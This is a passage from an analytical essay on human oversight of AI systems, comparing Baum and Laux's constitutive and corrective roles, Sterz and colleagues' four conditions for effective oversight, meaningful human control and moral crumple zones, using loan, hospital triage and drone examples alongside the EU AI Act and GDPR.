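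A person in a corrective role can still be necessary for a particular output. If the officer vetoes a refusal and writes an approval instead, that approval would not exist without her. Her role is still corrective because the process can produce outputs without her. If she had been absent, the applicant would still have received a letter, but it would have been the mistaken refusal.

The definitions cover only what people do at *runtime*, while the system is in use. The contractor who sorted old CVs to train the hiring company's tool therefore has neither role, even though the tool would not exist in its present form without him. Some such restriction is necessary, because otherwise everyone who worked on a system, including the people who wired the data centre, would be constitutive of its decisions.

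### One loan process in five designs

The bank could involve its loan officer in at least five ways.

| Design | What happens if she does nothing | Her role |
|---|---|---|
| She has to approve each letter | No letters go out | Constitutive |
| She has one hour to veto a letter | Every letter goes out after an hour | Corrective, synchronous |
| She reviews the day's batch and releases it | The whole batch stays where it is | Constitutive |
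| She audits the results monthly and changes the thresholds | Letters go out, and the old thresholds stay in force | Corrective, asynchronous |
| She sets limits for the system in advance and revises them | Letters go out under the limits last set | Corrective, anticipatory |

Baum and Laux divide correction into three modes according to when the person acts. In synchronous correction, she monitors the process as it runs and intervenes before an output takes effect. In asynchronous correction, she reviews outputs afterwards, from logs or in an audit, and changes later outputs. In anticipatory correction, she sets constraints before the system operates.

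In the batch design, no applicant receives a letter until the officer releases the batch, so her role is constitutive for all 300 letters, including those whose files she never opened. This design is the easiest to misclassify because her job looks like an audit. She starts work after the system has finished, and she may open only 20 of the files. Whether her role is constitutive evidently doesn't depend on how much of her judgement went into a letter. If the bank changed a setting so that unreleased batches went out at midnight, her role would become corrective without her doing anything differently.

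In the monthly audit, she might notice that self-employed applicants do badly because the system treats irregular income as a sign of risk, and she might lower the threshold for them. This helps people who apply in April, but applicants the bank refused in March stay refused unless it reopens their cases.

Asynchronous correction can be so indirect that it hardly counts as correction. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), including Baum, followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The study classifies this as asynchronous correction. However, the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, and used them to update the assistant only once. Until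 then, the assistant would have behaved the same way if the tutors had written nothing. They could correct it only through the lecturer, who decided whether their comments had any effect.

The tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered even after the researchers redesigned the interface. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing sense of impact is "not an interface problem but an oversight problem". A loan officer whose monthly report goes to a committee that rarely reads it would be in the same position. To classify her role, we would need to know both what she writes in her reports and what the committee does with them.

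Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as corrective, even though nothing has gone wrong yet, because the system could run without the limits and behaves differently with them. For example, the officer might allow the system to approve loans of up to €5,000 by itself, forbid it to use postcodes, and require it to pass on any application with contradictory income data. The reasoning works less well for a cut-off score. Without one, the system could not approve or refuse anybody, so whoever sets the score seems to contribute something necessary.

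One way to resolve this is to restrict the definitions to runtime. Once the bank is using the cut-off, it is part of the default chain, and the officer's corrective role is her power to revise it. On this reading, a manager who picked a cut-off in January and never returned to it helped to design the process but doesn't correct it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the anticipatory mode as a repeated cycle of setting limits, running the system, inspecting the results and revising the limits.

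### Provider runtime and deployer runtime

What counts as "in advance" also depends on whose point of view we take. Baum and Laux place the three modes in a nested model, in which the provider and the deployer each go through a cycle of design, runtime and inspection. The bank configures the system, uses it and looks at the results. For the software firm that sold the system, all of this happens during a single long runtime. In its own inspection phase, the firm might study fault reports from several banks and issue an update.

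To the firm, its update is asynchronous correction because it responds to past outputs, but to a bank that installs the system a week later, the update is just part of the product. When the officer lowers the threshold at the end of March, she is likewise both reacting to March's refusals and setting a limit for April. Asynchronous and anticipatory correction therefore alternate in a process that runs for years, and they are much harder to tell apart than a required approval and a veto. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they did oversight work before, during and after a task, but also planned jointly with the AI system, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three modes.

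### Thinking with the system or apart from it

The causal role leaves open how the person reaches her judgement. Baum and Laux therefore add a second dimension. In *complementary* arrangements, the person and the system each form a judgement separately. In *hybrid* ones, the system's way of representing the problem has become part of how the person thinks about it. The two dimensions are independent of each other, so there are four combinations, for which Baum and Laux give these examples:

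| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | A judge receives a score for the risk of reoffending, but has to decide on parole herself | A surgeon operates through a display on which AI marks different kinds of tissue |
| Corrective | A safety operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when needed | A clinician oversees an early-warning system in intensive care after long experience with its predictions |

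The judge weighs the score together with legal reasoning and her own impressions of the case. The surgeon cannot separate the machine's output from her own judgement, because the display shows boundaries and risk zones that she would not otherwise see. She has no earlier, unaided judgement to compare with the machine's.

The clinician is the least obvious case. She can override the system's priorities and adjust its alarms, so her role is corrective. But repeated exposure to the system's predictions has changed her idea of what a dangerous decline looks like, and she relies on this idea even when she overrules an alert.

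The surgeon may well operate better with the display, so hybrid thinking isn't a defect in itself. But it creates a problem for oversight, because assessing a system requires some judgement independent of it. If the loan officer has learned over two years to see applicants as the system does, as "thin files" and "unstable incomes", her agreement with a refusal is weak evidence that the refusal was right.

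Baum and Laux think the combination of a corrective role and hybrid thinking is probably rare. That seems optimistic, because anyone who monitors the same system for years will learn from it, if only because its alerts determine which cases she looks at. They accept that the dimension is a spectrum and that empirical research is needed to measure where someone falls on it. Even their judge might not keep her own view as separate as the table suggests. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse.

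### The argument that an overseer has to be outside

Baum and Laux define a human overseer of a process as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor it and intervene if necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. We can also use this definition as a test by asking whether the officer could notice and respond if the system began to refuse the wrong people, and whether the bank has prepared her to do so.

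The definition includes the phrase "if and only if—and if, then because", which means that a person is an overseer because of her preparation and position. Neither a job title nor luck can make her one. A technician who happens to see a strange log entry and shuts the system down has corrected the process, but nobody had prepared him to monitor it, so he isn't an overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* likewise treats oversight as a role that does not arise incidentally and that an organisation has to assign explicitly. The purpose of the role is to reduce risk, so an officer who misses one error is still an overseer, but someone who could never make a substantial difference is not.

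The argument for placing oversight outside the decision starts from the definition of overseeing a process as supervising it, monitoring it and intervening in it while it runs. These activities are directed at the process from outside its main causal chain, so a person acting as overseer is not a necessary link in that chain and need not be involved in every individual decision. In the paper's terms, "Human Oversight implies a HOTL role", where HOTL stands for "human on the loop".

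Baum and Laux's argument depends almost entirely on the premise that supervision comes from outside the decision, which they present as true by definition. Other papers seem to use "oversight" differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts approval checkpoints, on-the-loop monitoring and batch review as forms of human oversight. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements for AI agents that have proved reliable, which suggests that a developer can reduce oversight gradually. For Baum and Laux, removing a required approval changes the kind of role a person has. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "human in the loop" a common approach to human oversight, and describes a person who both authorises important actions and guards against unintended harm.

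Baum and Laux defend their definition by arguing that if a process needs a person to act before it can function, she is an actor within it and in effect a component of its operating logic. For example, a loan officer who has to sign 300 letters a day may catch an error, but her role is to get the letters signed. The bank has built its process around her signature, so it will notice sooner if she stops signing than if she stops reading the letters.

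One objection is that the officer whose approval is required can do everything that the officer with a veto can do, since she can stop any letter by refusing to sign it. It seems strange that she should not count as an overseer because the process also waits for her. Baum and Laux can reply that she may be an overseer too, but not *by virtue of* her signature. If we count the scoring as a separate process, it runs without her and she can overrule its results, so she has a corrective role towards it. This is a good reply, but it weakens the claim. The claim now rules out only the inference from "she has to approve it" to "she oversees it", and officers who review each case properly before signing can still be overseers.

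That inference is certainly bad. An officer who clicks "approve" on every letter without reading the file is a necessary part of the process, but nobody is monitoring the system. According to Faas and colleagues, who adopt the same taxonomy, a gate that people pass routinely provides no oversight.

However, rubber-stamping doesn't show that oversight has to be corrective, because people in corrective roles can be equally careless. An officer who never opens the list during her veto hour provides no oversight either. When Baum and Laux write that effective monitoring from outside may be better than perfunctory approval, they are comparing a good version of one role with a bad version of the other. We would learn more about the roles by comparing two careful officers or two careless ones. Baum and Laux also don't assume that the corrective role is easier. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies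 of Automation* (1983) on how automation can make the remaining human work more demanding, and point out that a monitor must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from doing the task.

### Why Article 14 might protect people better than Article 22

On Baum and Laux's view, a well-run veto window under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act could protect a loan applicant better than a mandatory signature under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though Article 22 seems to offer more protection. Going by Article 22's wording, a person who only clicks is enough to avoid it. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which they think only someone with a real capacity to monitor and intervene can provide.

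The contrast is accurate about the wording of Article 22 but less accurate about how authorities apply it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the EU guidelines, which rule out "fabricating human involvement". Under these guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if somebody routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. This and the Uber judgment make a purely formal signature a risky defence under Article 22 as well. In the same passage, the guidelines use the word "oversight" for what a person does within the decision, a usage Baum and Laux want to avoid.

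Article 14 also has gaps, since it covers only high-risk systems and leaves much to the deployer. A fairer conclusion might be that requiring human oversight to be effective protects people better than requiring only that a human be present, whichever article contains the requirement. An effectiveness requirement could also apply to a person inside the decision, and the guidelines on Article 22 already partly support this.

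Baum and Laux base their reading of Article 14 on their own definitions. They hold that its standard, "properly interpreted", requires more than a person's presence in the loop. They class the oversight that the Act demands as a corrective role that also requires preparation and capacity. It is less certain that the drafters had only corrective roles in mind, and the confirmations required by paragraph 5 fit this reading poorly. Baum and Laux want clear categories because they think the criteria for effective oversight differ between the two roles.

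### Where one process ends and another begins

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" only make sense for a specific process, not for a system as a whole. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car that needs the driver's input before it changes its route but steers and brakes by itself. The driver has a constitutive role in navigation, because the car can't change its route without her. She has a corrective role in the driving, because the car continues without her and she can take over if it malfunctions.

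The bank's process can be divided in a similar way. The officer who approves each letter is outside the process if it ends with the score, but part of it if it ends with the letter. Both descriptions are true, so the bank could tell the data protection authority that a person takes part in every lending decision, and tell the authority responsible for the AI Act that a person outside the scoring process oversees it. The taxonomy can't settle whether this is acceptable, since it applies only after someone has drawn the boundaries.

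Perhaps the most sensible rule is to start from the output that affects the applicant and work backwards. The CJEU did something similar in SCHUFA when it treated a score as a decision because lenders almost always followed it. But this rule can also lead to more than one process, since a low score could affect an applicant at several banks, each with its own officer and default chain.

An overseer who reviews a decision and lets it stand still has a corrective role under the definitions. Suppose the officer looks at a refusal during her veto hour, finds it correct and does nothing. Her role isn't constitutive, because the refusal would have gone out without her. The refusal does depend on her in one sense, since she could have stopped it and chose not to. But if that were enough for a constitutive role, every attentive overseer would have one, and only inattentive overseers would count as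 corrective.

This answer fails if the process checks whether someone is watching. For example, a car might slow down and stop whenever the driver looks away from the road. She does not steer and may never intervene, but the car will not keep moving without her attention. By the test of absence her role is constitutive, even though she only monitors. One could treat the attention check as separate from the driving. That seems reasonable, but then whether her role is constitutive depends on how the process is divided.

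### One person in two roles

The driver has two roles towards different parts of the same car. Baum and Laux call such cases *role duality* and see no contradiction in them. The same loan officer can be a necessary part of the lending process when she signs letters and its overseer when she watches for signs that the system is going wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly separates a *task layer*, where people and AI do the work, from an *oversight layer*, and treats "user" and "overseer" as roles one person can combine. Its example is a radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans, overrides particular findings and reports recurring errors.

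The two roles are harder to separate in the radiologist's daily work than in theory. When the tool flags a spot on a scan as a haemorrhage and she decides that it is not one, the same decision is both a diagnosis and a correction of the AI. A log of her overrides would not show which role she was in.

The main worry, however, is that the roles may conflict. The bank expects its loan officer to get the letters out, and if she halts the system to investigate a suspicion, she creates her own backlog. If she discovers that it has been misreading payslips since the spring, she also learns that she has been signing the faulty results all that time. Her familiarity with the system from daily work helps her spot odd cases, but she may also lose the critical distance that oversight requires. Baum and Laux mention conflicts of interest and automation bias among the dangers.

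The obvious solution is to have someone else oversee, but a small bank may have nobody else who understands the loans. Baum and Laux suggest two remedies for such cases.

One option is to add overseers at other levels. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. Systemic oversight covers patterns across many outputs, as when a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. If the loan officer can't be independent in the real-time layer, an analyst who compares refusal rates across branches could be. The provider's own inspections are another outside check, though the provider has a commercial interest in the results.

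This remedy helps future applicants more than the one whose file the officer is reviewing. A single misread payslip would not show up in a monthly average, so that applicant still depends on the officer with the two roles. Extra overseers can also hinder each other. Applying their framework to a hiring case, the researchers found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two formally designated overseers.

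The other remedy is to design the system to counteract the officer's biases. Baum and Laux suggest mechanisms that reveal when her working judgement departs from an independent benchmark. To interrupt her habit of agreeing with the system, the bank's software could prompt her to enter her own decision before it displays the score. Or it could mix in old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows, then show her the ones that both she and the system got wrong.

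Comparing the officer's judgement with a benchmark works only if the benchmark is independent. A second model trained on the same past loans may well repeat the first one's mistakes. Old applications have a different drawback. The bank usually doesn't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so the benchmark is weakest for wrongful refusals. Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension between the roles, which they treat as a design problem that a deployer can reduce but not solve.

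## The view that oversight depends on the overseer's powers, knowledge and reasons

A veto is of little use to a loan applicant if the officer who holds it doesn't understand the score, is too tired to read the file, or doesn't care who gets refused. Baum and Laux accept this, and some researchers start from the qualities an overseer needs rather than from her place in the process. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, including Kevin Baum, give the most detailed account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that a person can do this reliably only if she has an action available that would avert the harm, knows about it, is able to carry it out, and wants to.

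### The four conditions

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to sort arriving patients by urgency. A nurse oversees the system and can change any patient's priority.

*Causal power* means being able to establish "a sufficient causal connection" to whatever matters in the situation, above all the risk. What is sufficient depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. The nurse has only a pseudo-option if she can raise a priority on her screen but the software that calls patients into treatment rooms keeps using the old one. The patient will then still wait, even if the nurse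 is alert, well informed and conscientious.

*Epistemic access* means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what would happen if they intervened. Suppose the nurse's changes do take effect, but the system uses a patient's pulse and not their medication. Beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, can keep the pulse low in someone who is bleeding internally. The nurse knows this, but nobody has told her that the system doesn't use medication data, so she accepts a low priority for a patient in serious danger.

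*Self-control* means that the overseer "can decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and follow through. A nurse who has been awake for twenty hours might notice a wrong priority, decide to correct it, and fall asleep before doing so. The job itself can also cause a loss of self-control, since overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. This condition is the hardest to isolate, because an overseer who stops paying attention soon lacks knowledge as well.

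*Fitting intentions* are "intentions that are fitting for their role". The overseer has to want to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system might use his override to push down applicants of colour. He has the power to intervene, understands the system and is in full control of himself, but he causes the kind of harm he is there to prevent. A nurse who approves everything so that she can go home early also lacks fitting intentions.

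An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. On this account, competence matters only because it makes those conditions more likely to be met, so it is not a fifth condition. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call someone effective when she is effective enough for the context, but they deliberately leave open how much is enough. This is reasonable in a general definition, but it gives a hospital no threshold for judging whether its nurse is good enough.

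A more serious difficulty is that the definition concerns what the overseer can do, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* measures effectiveness by the reduction in harm. Suppose a well-meaning, alert nurse with full override powers often changes priorities that were right, so that patients do worse than they would have with the system alone. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she must have lacked epistemic access, since they count knowledge as sufficient only if it achieves the purpose of oversight. But then nobody can be sure that she meets the condition until the results are known, which makes the list less useful for choosing or training overseers.

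### Effectiveness and moral responsibility

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had some causal influence on it, knew enough about what she was doing, and was in control of her actions. Because these are also the first three conditions for effective oversight, Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The racist admissions overseer shows why fitting intentions are necessary, since he is fully responsible for what he does but is a terrible overseer.

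Under this formula, if the nurse could not have known that the system ignores medication, it would be unfair to blame her for the patient's death. For the same reason, the hospital can't claim that she was an effective safeguard against that error. More than one person can be responsible, and the hospital's managers are to blame if they knew about the gap and could have closed it. Sterz and colleagues warn that courts should not take this as a definition of legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law.

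The formula works less well for a nurse who arrives drunk. She lacks self-control during her shift, so the formula, read literally, implies that she isn't responsible for the errors she lets through, although most people would blame her. She plausibly met all three conditions earlier, when she decided to drink before work. If so, we can't settle who is responsible by looking only at the moment when an error got through.

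### How the conditions match the AI Act

Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with a version of the AI Act from shortly before its adoption in 2024, which already included the five points of Article 14(4).

| Provision | What it concerns | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a) | Understanding the system's capacities and limits, and monitoring it | Epistemic access |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control, perhaps also intentions |
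| Article 14(4)(c) | Interpreting the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Not using the system, or overriding its output | Causal power and self-control |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Intervening or stopping the system | Causal power and self-control |
| Article 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | Epistemic access and causal power |
| No clear counterpart | Wanting to reduce the risks | Fitting intentions |
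| Not in Article 14(4) | Understanding the system's input | Epistemic access |

The match for self-control is weaker than it appears in the table. Article 14(4) applies to the provider, who can build an override button but cannot control how long the hospital's shifts are. The word "support" in Article 26(2) is probably the closest thing to a duty to keep overseers awake, since it could cover breaks and staffing.

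The law has no clear counterpart to fitting intentions because it regulates what people do rather than why they do it. Sterz and colleagues point out that the Act's heavy penalties give people a reason to comply. But the hospital would face those penalties rather than the nurse, so they affect her intentions only through how her employer responds.

An employer can do quite a lot to motivate overseers, because motivation depends partly on the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three computer scientists or psychologists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for wrongly awarded points or concentrated on borderline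 cases. A workshop with twelve people can't establish how overseers behave over months, but someone doing the job the participants described could easily give up on it. Rules meant to make overseers more careful can also have the opposite effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who has to file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone to avoid explaining herself.

The missing reference to inputs matters in the beta blocker case. The nurse can interpret "low urgency" correctly, as point (c) requires, without knowing that the system had no information about the patient's drugs. Point (a), which covers the system's limitations, seems to apply if the system never uses that type of data. It is less clear whether point (a) covers an error in one patient's data, such as a pulse reading from a loose sensor, which the nurse could notice only by looking at the input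 herself.

Sterz and colleagues concede that their account is "less helpful in assessing whether something is human oversight", and add that their definition fits many roles in the development and use of AI. A doctor who has to confirm every priority could meet all four conditions, and so could an engineer who tests the system before the hospital buys it. We can therefore use their account to judge whether the doctor is good at reducing risk, but not whether she is an overseer or only part of the decision process.

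### Dividing the work between several people

No one person in a large hospital is likely to have all the knowledge and authority that effective oversight requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore treats oversight as something an organisation does. Its framework makes people optional in the task layer, where the work gets done, but requires them in the oversight layer, so a fully automated triage system would still need a human overseer.

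Overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, whether they work in real time, on systemic problems or on compliance. In the framework's radiology example, the radiologist corrects individual reports, while a clinical safety officer tracks error rates on a dashboard. The clinical lead can suspend the tool for certain conditions and report the fault to the vendor. The radiologist doesn't need the power to suspend the tool herself, as long as her warning reaches someone who has it.

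Monitoring can fail because the relevant information is unavailable, or because the overseer does not notice it or misinterprets it. Intervention depends on whether she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and on whether she can feasibly do so without unacceptable downsides. These requirements are close to the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, whom the framework cites, but an organisation can divide them among several people. Dividing them creates a new risk, because the quality of the oversight then depends on how well those people communicate, for example when the radiologist sees the errors but only the clinical lead can stop the tool.

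The framework also distinguishes three goals, each more demanding than the one before. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and she must understand the situation well enough to do so safely. *Error detection* requires her to find wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. *Synergy* requires her to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, ideally so that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

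A nurse can be good at detecting errors without achieving synergy. Suppose the triage system is right about 90 patients out of 100. The nurse corrects six of the ten mistakes, but also changes eight priorities that were right. The hospital ends up with 88 correct priorities, two fewer than if she had done nothing. A log of her successful corrections would not show the eight mistakes she introduced. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) doesn't settle which of the three goals the hospital has to reach.

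### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force but not on what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose a philosophical definition and argue that being in the loop is not sufficient for control. They borrow the example of an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". If the weapon cannot fire without her, her role is constitutive and she could hardly be more important causally, yet nothing about the target affects whether she presses the button.

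Their definition has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. To explain this, they adapt a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. Take software that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies. It tracks the difference only if both of these statements are true in a wide range of settings:

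- If the animal were a wolf, the software would classify it as a wolf.
- If the animal were not a wolf, the software would not classify it as a wolf.

In a well-known case, image-recognition software learned to identify wolves by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It did well on similar pictures but would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon has to avoid this kind of error about reasons as well as facts. If a commander would call off an attack because there were children at the target, the weapon should also not attack when children are there.

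A system can track reasons without anyone intervening while it operates. Engineers can even improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under human control on a road with a separate lane for such cars, because it would never encounter a cyclist there.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Tracing therefore gives a better account of the drunk nurse than a definition that considers only her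 condition during the shift.

A system may respond to some of a person's reasons but not others. As Baum and colleagues explain, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons by how far they are from a particular action. Near reasons are narrow and immediate, such as the intention to brake now. Distant reasons include plans, values and social norms, such as a driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might brake and merge perfectly while taking a fast, dangerous road that its owner would not have chosen. Baum and colleagues apply the idea of distant reasons to AI agents that work from instructions set in advance.

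The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has raised a difficulty for tracking. Some reasons may apply to everybody, such as the fact that an action would save a life. If a system responds to such a reason, it isn't responding to one person's reasons, so tracking can't establish who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons belong to people through their roles, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality. This answer works only where somebody has a well-defined role, and they accept that this limits the cases their account covers.

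Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a case in which control fails although everybody means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect the commanders to decide when it is safe. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. Suppose we add that a commander can recall the weapon at any time. She then has a corrective role, and a second recall button would not improve her causal position. Tracing still fails, because no single person both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it.

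The same thing could happen in the hospital if the IT staff know that the triage system ignores medication while the nurse knows only that she is responsible for the patients. This can easily happen when an organisation divides oversight between layers. Besides giving everybody a task, the organisation would have to make sure that at least one person has both the knowledge and the responsibility.

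Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee that a system is safe or does good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. Sterz and colleagues would not call her an effective overseer, because her intentions don't fit the role. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, but the commander's case suggests that control can be meaningful without being effective in their sense. Meaningful control ensures that someone is responsible for the harm, but not that the harm is reduced, which is the purpose of effective oversight.

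### Who gets the blame

When a system fails, people often blame the person closest to it, even if she could have done little to prevent the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on other readings, which misled them into thinking there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, and an Associated Press report mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control.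 In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power, because they could override the safety system, but lacked epistemic access. They would have overseen the plant better if they had had less power or more information.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged.

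Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless, and her evidence has limits. She studies a few famous accidents and their coverage, mostly in the American press, and focuses on perceived blame rather than legal liability. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, fits her argument less well than Three Mile Island. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, but Elish writes that the pilots had enough information to react. She argues that automation had left the junior pilots with too little practice in flying by hand. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, because investigators had found the fault before the accidents became widely known.

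Oversight laws could make the problem worse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of emergency-management technologies, predicts that moral crumple zones are especially likely where a human-in-the-loop requirement amounts to rubber-stamping. The person who signs has no real influence on the decision but is recorded as having approved it.

Several experiments suggest that people do blame operators in this way. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an experiment in which 260 online participants read about a hospital's AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who then died a preventable death. In one version, the system's decisions depended on a nurse's authorisation. In another, she intervened only when necessary, and in a third, people gave up control once the system was running. Participants rated the responsibility of the nurse, the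 AI system, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

Ratings of the AI system were effectively the same in all three versions. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were almost the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on it, and changed only when she was out of the loop. The change was very large for the nurse, at more than 1.39 standard deviations, and was at least 0.73 for the others.

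A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital met the tracking and tracing conditions, which philosophers consider necessary for control. This had no detectable effect on how responsible people held the nurse, but it did affect their ratings of the IT staff and the board. The researchers conclude that design failures shift blame up the hierarchy. They call the effect pronounced, which seems too strong, because the two conditions explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, once the effect of loop position is set aside.

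*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people blamed a human more for an AI system's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control, even when there was no time to do so. TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, describes a study of partly automated cars in which participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes, although they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid them. Participants in both studies were reading about invented accidents, and a court that hears from experts could well reach a different view. But the findings are a reason to be careful about giving someone an override she can't realistically use, because it may do little for safety while making her look guilty.

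Overseers seem more sensitive to how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the drone handed control to the participant, who saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action was available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every choice led to a crash.

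People with only one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other three groups, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Participants could always reject everything, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. The results support the link that Sterz and colleagues draw between real options and responsibility, at least as people experience it.

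People in the experiment also made the best decisions when they had no meaningful choice, which is uncomfortable for defenders of oversight. The group with only one available action did better than the others, and reducing the number of actions from six to two brought no detectable improvement. This is partly due to the design, because the simulated AI never removed the right answer in the first nine emergencies. If an AI sometimes removed the right answer, a person who could only click on its suggestion could not protect against that error.

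### Whether the causal categories are still needed

These experiments might suggest that we could do without the distinction between constitutive and corrective roles. The public hardly distinguishes a nurse in the loop from one on the loop, and the drone overseers all had the same place in the process but felt responsible to different degrees. Sterz and colleagues do not mention the distinction in their conditions either. A nurse who has to confirm each priority and a nurse who can veto it both have causal power.

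But to find out whether the nurse has causal power, an inspector has to know what happens to a patient when she changes a priority and what happens when she does nothing. What happens when she does nothing is the default chain, on which Baum and Laux base their categories. It also determines what goes wrong when one of the other conditions fails. If a nurse who has to confirm each priority falls asleep, patients wait unsorted, which could kill someone in an emergency department. If a nurse with a veto falls asleep, patients are treated on time but in the wrong order whenever the system is mistaken. The two nurses also need different knowledge, because the first is shown every case, while the second has to work out which ones deserve her attention.

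The four conditions therefore presuppose a causal description of the nurse's role, but they don't require her to have one role rather than the other. Baum and Laux take a similar view. They call their taxonomy "deliberately more minimal" than meaningful human control and regard the literature on such control as a natural complement to it.

This is less convincing for meaningful human control than for the four conditions. The tracking condition can concern the reasons of designers or lawmakers, and the tracing condition can lead back to a programmer who left the project before a hospital switched the system on. A triage system could in principle meet both the tracking and tracing conditions with nobody in or on the loop. It would then be under meaningful human control but would not satisfy Article 14(1), which requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use.

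## The view that human involvement comes in measurable degrees

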